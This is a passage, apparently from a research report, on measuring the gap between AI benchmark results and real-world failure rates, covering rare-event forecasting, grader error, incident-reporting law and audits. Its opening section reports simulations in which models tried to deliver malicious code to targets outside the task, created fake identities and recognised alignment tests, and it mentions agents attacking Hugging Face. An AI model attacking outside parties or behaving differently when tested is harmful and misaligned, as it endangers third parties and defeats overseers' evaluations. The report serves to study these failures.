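Replaying one incident covers only one situation, so Järviniemi and colleagues also automatically generated 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and named a permitted target. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

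| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

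Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attacked in the 100 challenges, although they often did in the replay. This is probably because a model in the replay starts from a summary of work in which it has already picked a target and prepared to act, whereas in the challenges it has to decide to attack on its own.

The low rates also have different causes. In GPT-5.5's reasoning, the reasons against attacking were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. In Opus 5.5's reasoning, they were mostly harm or the limits of the task. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8 percent may be too low. It also created a fake identity in 27 percent of runs, so its failure rate would be much higher under a stricter definition of failure.

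Test awareness makes the improvement in newer Anthropic models hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, although it identified one 45 percent of the time when asked afterwards. The newer models flagged a possible test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much the models have improved and how much they have learned to recognise the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the change.

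Tests of GPT-6 Astra may instead overstate how readily it would attack in real use, because a model that thinks nothing is real may attack more readily. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI ran this kind of test before the model's release and found more attacks than with earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues still treat these attacks as important evidence, because a model can wrongly believe it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 did so in July, and they cite an OpenAI finding that models showed this belief in 0.76 percent of internal traffic from real use.

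In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The Mythos 5.1 figure is about 100 times AISI's rate of 0.3 percent. The two results don't contradict each other, because the scenarios and the definitions of failure differ, but neither measures the model's general failure rate.

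### From a replay to expected incidents

A replay estimates how often a model fails once a dangerous situation has arisen. To predict incidents, that rate has to be combined with the number of such situations:

expected incidents = number of times the triggering situation arises × failure rate given that situation

AISI's results don show how often the relevant situation occurs in real use. The situation is roughly that an agent is stuck on a difficult task, can reach the internet, and could make progress by attacking someone outside the task. At a failure rate of 60 percent, 10 such situations a year would produce 6 attempted attacks, and 10,000 would produce 6,000. The failure rate is also uncertain because it comes from simulations.

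A failure rate and the number of runs it is multiplied by have to describe the same situation. Mythos 5 attacked in every replay with all 16 statements, but each replay started from a point that perhaps only one of the 43 original runs had reached. If so, multiplying the failure rate of nearly 100 percent by the total number of runs would overestimate the number of attacks by a factor of about 43.

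Incidents can also become rarer while the model stays the same. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests, so the triggering situation should arise less often there. A company could estimate how many such situations occur in its own products by searching its logs for stuck agents with internet access, including those that did nothing wrong.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a test

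Sometimes there is no incident to replay. A model might pass 1,000 test questions and then fail on one of the next million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this from the questions on which the model came closest to failing. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Collect a test set of queries of the kind that people will send after release.
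2. For each query, estimate the probability p that a reply shows the bad behaviour. This takes many replies to the same query, or a calculation from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
3. Turn p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
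5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. The score at that point gives the forecast for the worst query.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the failure probability by the same factor, here two thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should have a failure probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

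Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, mostly older ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. For the worst query across a wider range of settings, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close. Some of the others must have been very far off, because the average error there was a factor of about 50, though a simpler statistical method had an average error of about 250. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

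To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A model can convey the same information in many other ways, so this understates the risk. A smaller experiment counted any reply containing a key word as a failure, and its forecasts of whether the worst query's failure probability would exceed one half were correct 75 percent of the time.

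The method assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the later ones and that the line continues beyond the data. Attackers who learn from failed attempts would violate the first assumption. The second is hard to check with ten points, and an unusual test set can shift the whole forecast.

### Oversampling risky cases

Researchers can also test a higher proportion of risky cases than occurs in real use, then correct for the difference. Suppose a company flags 1 percent of its conversations as risky. It reviews 1,000 flagged conversations and finds 30 failures, then reviews 1,000 others and finds none. The flagged conversations fail 3 percent of the time but make up 1 percent of all conversations, so they add 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would probably have contained one failure or none.

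The estimate is least certain for the conversations that the company didn't flag. If reviewers find no failures in 1,000 of them, the true failure rate among unflagged conversations could still be about 0.3 percent, ten times what the flagged group contributes to the overall rate. Oversampling flagged conversations therefore gives a good overall estimate only if the flags catch nearly all failures or the company also reviews a great many unflagged conversations.

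Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, oversample risky inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the input fixed and oversample risky replies:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity towards harmful replies.
2. Use part of the test set to adjust this version so that its harmful replies resemble those the original model would give.
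3. Sample several hundred replies to each query from the unsafe version, and have another model judge which are harmful.
4. Give each harmful reply a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the number of replies sampled.

If 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and each of those 50 was 1,000 times less likely under the original model than under the model that produced them, the original model's estimated risk of a harmful reply is 50 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would most likely have produced no harmful ones.

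Angell and colleagues tested small open models on 313 harmful requests. They compared their estimates with the results of sampling each request 10,000 times, and report similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Sampling each request only once would miss most of the requests that can draw a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent when it answered each one 10,000 times.

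Small changes in wording mattered even more. For one request, the worst of 25 rewordings raised another model's failure probability from about one in a million to 19 percent. An accurate estimate for one query is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will fail when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

To forecast the risk from unseen queries, Angell and colleagues pooled 7,725 rewordings of requests, used 30 percent of them for estimation and treated the rest as a simulated deployment. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy. The random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both parts, and the simulated deployment was only a little over twice the size of the estimation set. Jones and colleagues extrapolated further, by up to a factor of 1,000.

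The reweighting method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models. The estimate also omits any harmful reply that the judge misses. The experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering, which are very different from the agents in the July incidents. Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to longer conversations, which would require a model of how users respond.

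Nobody has checked either method against real deployment. Jones and colleagues also drew their simulated deployments from the same machine-written queries as their tests. When they calculate the chance of at least one failure, they treat the replies as independent:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent, assuming failures are independent. When agents share information, as in the attack on Hugging Face, their failures may not be independent, and this estimate can be badly wrong even if every individual probability is right.

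A developer could test either method by publishing a forecast of a failure's rate before release, then counting how often that failure occurs in production traffic. If the forecast is one failure in 10 million replies, the developer would have to search about 100 million replies to find ten failures, even with a perfect detector.

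## The data a measurement protocol would need, and who could supply it

None of the main attempts to track AI failures in real use has all the data needed to measure a gap and the resulting harm, but the missing data differs among them.

| Case | Exact version | Test result | Exposure | Failures found in use | Harms found | Same grader for test and use | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
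| AI Incident Database | Rarely | No | No | Only those that did harm or nearly did | Reported ones | No | Public |
| Waymo | All versions pooled | Not published | Miles | Crashes | Injuries | No | Crashes and miles public |
| London police face recognition | Same system, different threshold | Yes | Faces scanned | False alerts, not missed matches | No | No | Totals public |
| AI medical devices in the US | Device, not software version | No common score | No | Recalls and reports | Some | No | Public |
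| Penda's clinics in Kenya | Yes, for the trial | No | Consultations | Reviewed samples | Yes, by follow-up | No | Results public, records promised |
| Claude Code on GitHub | Model name | Yes | Pull requests | Failed checks, unmerged changes | No | No | Public |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Replies sampled | Graded sample | No | Yes | Rates public, conversations private |

Only the ChatGPT study has a full pair of benchmark and real-use results, and it has no data on harm. Penda followed up patients after harmful advice but has no benchmark result for its tool. Five of the seven cases have some measure of exposure, more than Santoro's argument would suggest, although researchers tend to study systems whose use they can count. A shared grader is the rarest item and probably one of the easiest to add, since it only requires judging both sets of outputs by the same standard.

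There is no official protocol to copy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage. It divides monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Measuring the gap belongs mostly to functionality, which covers whether a system keeps working as intended.

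### The fields and the reasons for them

The problems in the seven cases suggest nine fields:

- The exact version, including the model release, standing instructions, tools, settings and filters. London's police ran their software at a stricter threshold than the one behind the published error rate, which probably explains most of the fiftyfold difference in false alerts.
- Test results for each item. An average can't be reweighted to another task mix, and nobody can remove broken questions from it later.
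- The task mix in use, sorted into the same categories as the test items.
- Exposure, in a unit that the test also uses. A benchmark that scores single replies needs a count of replies, not of users or patients.
- Failures from a random sample, as well as those that people reported. The sample gives a rate, and the reports pick up severe failures too rare to appear in it.
- How each failure came to light. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. A company that installs a better monitor will count more failures even if the system hasn't changed.
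- Severity, including whether anyone acted on the output and what happened to them.
- Dates on which the failure began, someone noticed it, and the company changed something. The European Commission's incident template includes start and end dates, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them. The "end" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.
- A baseline, meaning the failure rate of people or of the previous system on the same work.

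No single organisation holds all of this data. The developer knows which release of the model is in use and how it scored on tests. The hospital, shop or police force that uses the model often knows what instructions it was given, what mix of tasks it handled and what happened afterwards. If the developer changes the model but keeps the product name, the hospital's records will mix two versions without anyone there knowing. So the developer has to give its customers a version identifier that changes whenever the model does.

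### An invented record

The company, the system and every number in this record are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | A ferry company's customer assistant: model release of 2 March 2026, instructions version 14, refund filter version 3 |
| Period | 1 April to 30 June 2026; new instructions on 1 July closed the record |
| Failure | A reply that gives a wrong fact about a fare, refund or sailing |
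| Test results | 60 failures on 2,000 refund questions (3%), 20 on 4,000 other questions (0.5%); item-level file attached |
| Task mix in use | 10% refund questions, 90% other |
| Exposure | 1.2 million replies |
| Random sample | 10,000 replies, 110 failures (1.1%) |
| Reports | 180 confirmed complaints, all from customers who lost money |
| Detection | 109 failures by sample review only, 179 by complaint only, 1 by both |
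| Severity | 6 of the 110 sampled failures cost the customer money, between £15 and £90 |
| Grader | The same three fare specialists, who didn't know which replies came from the test |
| Baseline | Call-centre staff: 80 wrong answers in a random sample of 5,000 (1.6%) |

For the same mix of tasks, the assistant fails more often in real use than in testing, by 0.35 percentage points (95 percent interval about 0.1 to 0.6). In the benchmark, it fails on 3 percent of refund questions and 0.5 percent of other questions. Refund questions make up a third of the benchmark but only a tenth of real use, so the benchmark failure rate for the real task mix is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75 percent, compared with 1.1 percent in the field. Without this adjustment, the benchmark rate is 80 in 6,000, or 1.33 percent, and the assistant appears to do better in use than in testing.

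The record also supplies the figures that incident databases lack. A failure rate of 1.1 percent over 1.2 million replies means about 13,200 failures. Six of the 110 failures in the sample did harm, which implies about 720 incidents in total. The company confirmed 180 complaints, so the reporting probability is about 25 percent. This estimate is very rough because the sample contains only six harmful failures. The number of incidents could be anywhere from about 270 to 1,500, and the reporting probability from 12 to 67 percent.

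The baseline helps the company decide whether to keep the assistant. The assistant makes fewer mistakes than the call centre, so the company may reasonably keep it despite the gap, provided that the questions people ask by phone aren't harder than the ones they type.

### How many uses someone has to check

A sample of 10,000 is enough to measure a failure rate of about 1 percent. Many of ChatGPT's failures are hundreds of times rarer, so measuring them requires proportionally larger samples.

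If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below 1 per 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 uses without a failure. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 474,000 uses in total.

Comparing two versions takes more. For a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power (it detects a real change four times out of five), the standard approximation is:

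uses per version = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 failures per 100,000 would take about 470,000 uses of each version. Reviewers would expect to find about 47 failures by the old version and 24 by the new one.

| Failure rate | Failure-free uses needed to show the rate is lower | Uses per version to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per 100,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
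| 10 per 100,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.7 million |
| 0.1 per 100,000 | 3 million | 47 million |

Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. Detecting a 20 percent fall in the failure rate, from 10 to 8 per 100,000 uses, would take about 3.5 million uses of each version. Two samples the size of OpenAI's, which had about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, could reliably detect a halving only if the old rate was at least about 7 per 100,000.

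These figures assume that uses are independent of one another, but one person may ask for the same forbidden thing 30 times, or write in a style that the system keeps misreading. The correction is the same as for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. With m uses per person and a correlation of ρ between them, both requirements are multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 20 uses per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the 300,000 to 585,000 and the 470,000 to about 920,000. A sample without failures gives no information about ρ, so the company has to estimate it from a more common failure and hope that ρ is similar for the rare one.

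Clustering is a serious problem for a pilot with a few hundred staff, because the same people appear in the data repeatedly. A company with hundreds of millions of users can largely avoid it by drawing single replies at random from all its traffic, since hardly anyone will appear in the sample twice.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Reading 300,000 replies at a minute each would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work. A language model can read them quickly, but it can make more mistakes than there are failures to find.

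The two numbers that matter are sensitivity, the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity, the share of good replies that it passes. The measured rate is:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.99 percent. In 100,000 replies, the grader finds 9 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags about 10 good replies. The measured rate is 19 per 100,000, almost double the true one.

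The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, reverses this calculation:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (19 − 10) ÷ 0.8999, or 10 per 100,000. But a small error in the specificity changes the answer a lot. If the specificity were 99.98 percent, the same measured rate would give an impossible corrected rate, slightly below zero. To estimate the specificity precisely enough, people would need to check hundreds of thousands of good replies, and the grader was meant to spare them that work.

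People could instead check every reply the grader flags, which would take less effort. In 470,000 replies, the grader would flag about 90, and checking them might take a day. This removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed failures to estimate. To estimate those, the company can mix known failures into the sample and count how many the grader catches, although planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones.

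False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If the true failure rate halves from 10 to 5 per 100,000, the measured rate falls only from 19 to 14.5, or by about a quarter. Detecting this smaller change would take about 1.3 million uses per version instead of 470,000.

Using the same grader for the benchmark and for real use doesn't cancel out its errors. On a benchmark of difficult prompts with a true failure rate of 5 percent, the same grader would measure 4.5 percent. In real use, the rate it measures is nearly double the true rate. The true failure rate on the benchmark is 500 times the true rate in real use, but the measured ratio is only about 240.

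Model graders may also disagree with experts about what a failure is. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites results on a sample of 30 scenarios from a benchmark for industrial maintenance agents. Human experts agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the model judge's reliability was 0.61.

### Choosing a benchmark that predicts failures

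A company with several benchmarks to choose from should prefer one whose scores predict failures in use. A simple correlation isn't enough to show this, because stronger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Scores on chess puzzles might correlate with correct refund advice for that reason alone. Adding the benchmark's scores to a general measure of ability has to predict failures better than the general measure does by itself.

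Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, show how to check for this. They ran 23 open models from six families on four common-sense benchmarks, revised versions of the same four, and eight smaller tasks that should require the same skills. Their procedure went roughly like this:

1. Measure each model's general ability by its size and its scores on three benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and science.
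2. Use those measures to predict performance on each of the eight tasks.
3. Add the common-sense scores and see whether the prediction improves.
4. Test each prediction on a family of models that played no part in fitting it.

The common-sense scores consistently helped predict performance on only a few of the eight tasks, most clearly recognising that someone holds a false belief and judging whether a story is physically possible. They added little or nothing for sarcasm. The revised benchmarks, which were meant to fix flaws in the originals, predicted performance no better, though removing bad questions is still worthwhile.

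The eight tasks are tests, some with fewer than 100 questions, so the study doesn't show whether any benchmark predicts failures in use. To find out, someone would have to replace the eight tasks with field failure rates for a couple of dozen systems from several developers. OpenAI has published suitable rates for four versions of one product, which is too few to separate what a benchmark predicts from what general ability predicts.

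Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to rank agents by "predictive validity", the correlation between an agent's rank on the scoring tasks and its rank on other tasks. Their main evidence comes from a 149-team competition in which the organisers compared public rankings with rankings on hidden tasks. The correlation was 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track, but the interval for the execution track, −0.64 to 0.45, is too wide to show whether the two rankings were related. The hidden tasks were also not deployment, and Patel and colleagues ran no new experiments.

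In the planning result, the rankings held up fairly well, but scores on the hidden tasks were 11.3 points lower on average. A benchmark can rank systems correctly and still badly understate how often they all fail. Someone choosing between two products mainly needs the ranking, but estimating how many customers will get wrong advice requires the failure rate, which rank correlations don't measure.

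*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) calls a benchmark complete for a decision if any two candidates with identical results should get the same decision. OpenAI's benchmark of difficult prompts does not meet this definition for extremism. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both scored zero failures, but their failure rates in real use were 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000. A company with a limit of 2 per 100,000 should release GPT-5.2 and hold back GPT-5.4, but it could not tell them apart from their benchmark results.

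Mansouri and Arai's own examples come from chemistry and materials science. In a toxicology dataset, they grouped compounds that had the same results on seven tests and looked at an eighth, for a stress response. In 97.9 percent of the groups, some compounds passed the eighth test and others failed. But one exception is enough to make a group mixed, and guessing the more common result in each group was wrong for only 1.19 percent of compounds.

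In a materials dataset, the same kind of guess was wrong 20.3 percent of the time. Mansouri and Arai reduced this to 0.13 percent by measuring the property directly whenever the benchmark did not settle the decision. The benchmark settled only about 2.5 percent of cases, so nearly all the improvement came from the direct measurements. They calculate that measuring directly is worthwhile if a measurement costs less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

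The direct way to measure an AI system's failures in real use is to grade a sample of that use, perhaps from a limited release. When a benchmark can't settle a decision, a company would do better to pay for that sample than to add more questions of the same kind to the benchmark.

### What the law makes companies report

The EU, California and New York have passed laws on incident reporting by some AI companies, but none of these laws would produce a pair of measurements.

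| Duty | Version | Exposure | Test results | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incident reports (Articles 55 and 73) | In the Commission's template | No | Not part of the incident report | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, monitoring (Article 72; code of practice, Measure 3.5) | No set method | No set method | No set method | No |
| California SB 53, incident reports | Not a required item | No | No | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
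| California SB 53, release reports | Model and release date | No | Summaries | Yes, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act | In release reports | No | Summaries in release reports | Release reports, plus an anonymised summary from 2028 |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell national authorities about serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The deadline is 2 days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Article 55 puts a similar duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who report to the EU's AI Office. Sidhu and colleagues describe fields for software and firmware versions in the Commission's template, but no field for the number of uses.

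Mengesha and colleagues note that the two kinds of report go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has to combine or publish them. A serious incident must also involve actual harm, so near misses don't count.

The EU's monitoring duties are more promising. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release, and Measure 3.5 of the code of practice for general-purpose models is similar. Both could cover exposure counts and random samples. But Mengesha and colleagues found that neither text specifies how to analyse the data, so one company could count complaints while another grades random samples, and nobody could compare the results.

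California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text archived by AGORA, lists four items for an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't list the model's version or the amount of use. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

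Few incidents will meet the law's reporting threshold, because most of its definitions require a death, an injury or damage on a very large scale, such as a billion dollars. One definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the event didn't meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

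SB 53 does better on test results, because it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Compliance is already in dispute. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI didn't publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Even if developers complied fully, nobody could reweight or regrade the test results from summaries alone.

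New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A potentially more important difference, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue rules requiring further reporting, including information after an incident. That office could probably ask for the model version and the number of uses without a new law. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

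In November 2026 California proposed wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The same month, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argued that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Lowering the reporting threshold would bring in more reports, but without exposure data they would have the same weakness as the public databases. Adding fields to the form for the exact version and the number of comparable uses in the period would help more with measuring the gap.

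### Privacy, trade secrets and audits

Companies have real reasons not to publish their logs. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and removing names doesn't reliably protect them. Sidhu and colleagues cite attacks that recover sensitive information from anonymised data. A company may also worry that published test questions will end up in training data, that attackers will exploit its instructions and filters if it publishes them, and that competitors will benefit from its usage figures.

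Most of these objections are to publishing conversations and configurations, which a useful record does not need to include. The invented ferry company's record contains no customer's words and identifies the instructions only by a version number, which is enough to show when they changed. Item-level test results can list each question's category and outcome without the question itself.

Outsiders can calculate a failure rate without knowing total usage. They need only the size of the random sample and the number of failures in it, such as 110 in 10,000. The total of 1.2 million replies matters only for estimating how many people were harmed. A company that refuses to reveal its traffic could therefore still publish the gap between its benchmark results and its failure rate in real use. Waymo's competitors, however, would have to publish their mileage, because crashes are too rare to estimate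 from a small sample of trips.

Trust is a harder problem, because a company that draws its own sample, grades it and publishes only two numbers could choose a week with few failures or a lenient grader. Voluntary reporting can also miss incidents and produce data that researchers can't compare, as Dixon and Frase (2024) found for healthcare in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*.

An outside auditor could deal with much of this by drawing the sample from the full log, grading it together with the test outputs on the company's premises, and publishing the counts. The auditor would also report what share of traffic the sample left out, such as temporary chats or business accounts. The auditor would still have to read private conversations, but reading a few thousand under a confidentiality agreement seems reasonable if it produces a trustworthy failure rate.

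California has begun to create organisations that could do this. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A California Assembly committee analysis lists various tech trade associations as opponents of SB 813. The state would have to add measuring failure rates in use to the auditors' work, since that is a different task from assessing safety.

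Auditors can fall back on public chat data, such as WildChat, when a company won't give them access. Outsiders can use WildChat to test a model or check a grader, but not to find the failure rate of a current product.

Researchers could get closer without the company's permission by paying volunteers to donate their conversations with today's assistants. Suppose 10,000 people each gave 30 replies, with a correlation of 0.05 between replies to the same person. The 300,000 replies would be equivalent to about 122,000 independent ones. If none contained a particular failure, that would be enough to show that the failure is rarer than about 2.5 per 100,000 replies. The volunteers would probably hold back their most sensitive conversations, and the researchers might not know which model version had replied.

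## How to test whether the gap is closing

One complete record gives the gap for one version of a system. Testing whether the gap is closing requires measuring it again for later versions and comparing the results. Even with exact failure rates, the same figures can show the gap closing, widening or staying the same, depending on how it is expressed.

### The answer depends on the scale

Suppose a system's success rate rises from 60 to 90 percent on a benchmark and from 30 to 60 percent in real use. Its failure rate then falls from 40 to 10 percent on the benchmark and from 70 to 40 percent in real use.

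| Measure of the gap | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the rates | 30 points | 30 points | Unchanged |
| Field failure rate ÷ benchmark failure rate | 1.75 | 4 | Wider |
| Odds ratio of failure | 3.5 | 6 | Wider |
| Benchmark success rate ÷ field success rate | 2 | 1.5 | Narrower |

The odds of failure are the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding. The odds ratio is the odds of failure in use divided by the odds of failure on the benchmark. At the start, the odds ratio is (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) = 3.5.

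All four calculations are correct. A gap can stay the same both in points and as a ratio only if it is zero or neither failure rate changes. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the general rule for medical research: if two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the two scales. Here the factors are the setting (test or real use) and time, so once systems improve, a nonzero gap must change in points, as a ratio, or both.

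Health researchers have the same problem when they compare groups. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, give the example of infant mortality in the US. Between 1950 and 1988, the difference between the Black and White rates nearly halved, from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births. But the Black rate went from 64 percent higher than the White rate to 107 percent higher, because the White rate fell by a larger proportion. Similarly, if a system's benchmark and field failure rates are both falling, the ratio of the field rate to the benchmark rate shrinks only if the field rate falls by a larger percentage.

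Moonesinghe and Beckles also calculated how often the two measures would move in the same direction if both rates changed at random. The measures would move together 97 percent of the time with rates of 20 and 19 percent, but only half the time with rates of 20 and 0.1 percent. The choice of measure therefore matters most for systems that almost never fail on a benchmark but often fail in use.

The choice between the difference and the ratio also affects what readers conclude. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, showed 40 students the death rates of two populations, along with a graph of either the difference or the ratio. When the difference was constant and the ratio rose, as in the example above, students shown the ratio answered that inequality had increased 65 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent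 for students shown the difference.

The difference between failure rates in real use and on the benchmark is useful for judging consequences. A gap of 30 percentage points means 300 more failures per 1,000 uses than expected from the benchmark, which a company needs to know when it decides how many people to employ to fix mistakes. The ratio of the two rates is better for forecasting, because a developer who multiplies test results by a fixed factor needs to know whether that factor still holds. The ratio is also useful for rare failures, because a fall from 20 to 10 per 100,000 uses barely changes the difference.

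The odds ratio is useful for comparing systems with very different failure rates. A ratio of failure rates can't exceed 2 if the benchmark failure rate is 50 percent, but the odds ratio has no upper limit. For rare failures, the two ratios are almost equal.

A company should publish both underlying rates, whether it reports the gap as a ratio or a difference. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* found that ratios and differences both depend on the overall level of the outcome, so neither means much without that level. For example, a gap of 0.5 percentage points is not impressively small if the field failure rate is only 0.6 percent.

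The same ambiguity arises when comparing strong and weak models. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro to resemble the short requests developers type, without changing the underlying problems. All seven models tested did worse. The strongest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9 to 45.9 percent, and the weakest, MiniMax M3, fell from 34.1 to 30.1 percent. DeepSeek lost twice as many percentage points as MiniMax, but only a slightly larger share of its original successes (15 percent, compared with 12 percent).

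### What can look like a closing gap

Even on a fixed scale, the measured gap can shrink for reasons other than a better model or a more realistic benchmark.

| Change | Why the gap seems to close | Data that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated or leaked benchmark | The benchmark failure rate is already near its floor, so only the field rate can fall | Results on fresh hidden items of the same kind |
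| Changed grader | The new grader passes field outputs that the old one would have failed | Both graders' verdicts on the same stored outputs |
| Easier use | People bring more of the tasks that the system handles well | The task mix in each period and the failure rate for each type of task |
| Better safeguards | A filter blocks bad replies in use but isn't part of the test | Filter versions, and test results with and without the filter |
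| Less reporting | Fewer failures reach the record | Failures in a random sample of uses |
| Users learning | People avoid requests that failed before, or word them better | Old requests replayed on the new model |

Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of benchmark tasks in each of two years, while its field failure rate falls from 20 to 10 percent. The gap shrinks from 19 points to 9. On a harder test of the same skills, its failure rate might have fallen from 16 to 4 percent. The gap would then grow from 4 points to 6, and the ratio from 1.25 to 2.5. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that scores on saturated benchmarks mostly reflect easy and medium tasks, which are the least like the unfamiliar and ambiguous work that companies do.

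A leaked benchmark usually makes the gap look wider. But if the developer then replaces it with a new one, the benchmark failure rate jumps and the gap seems to close.

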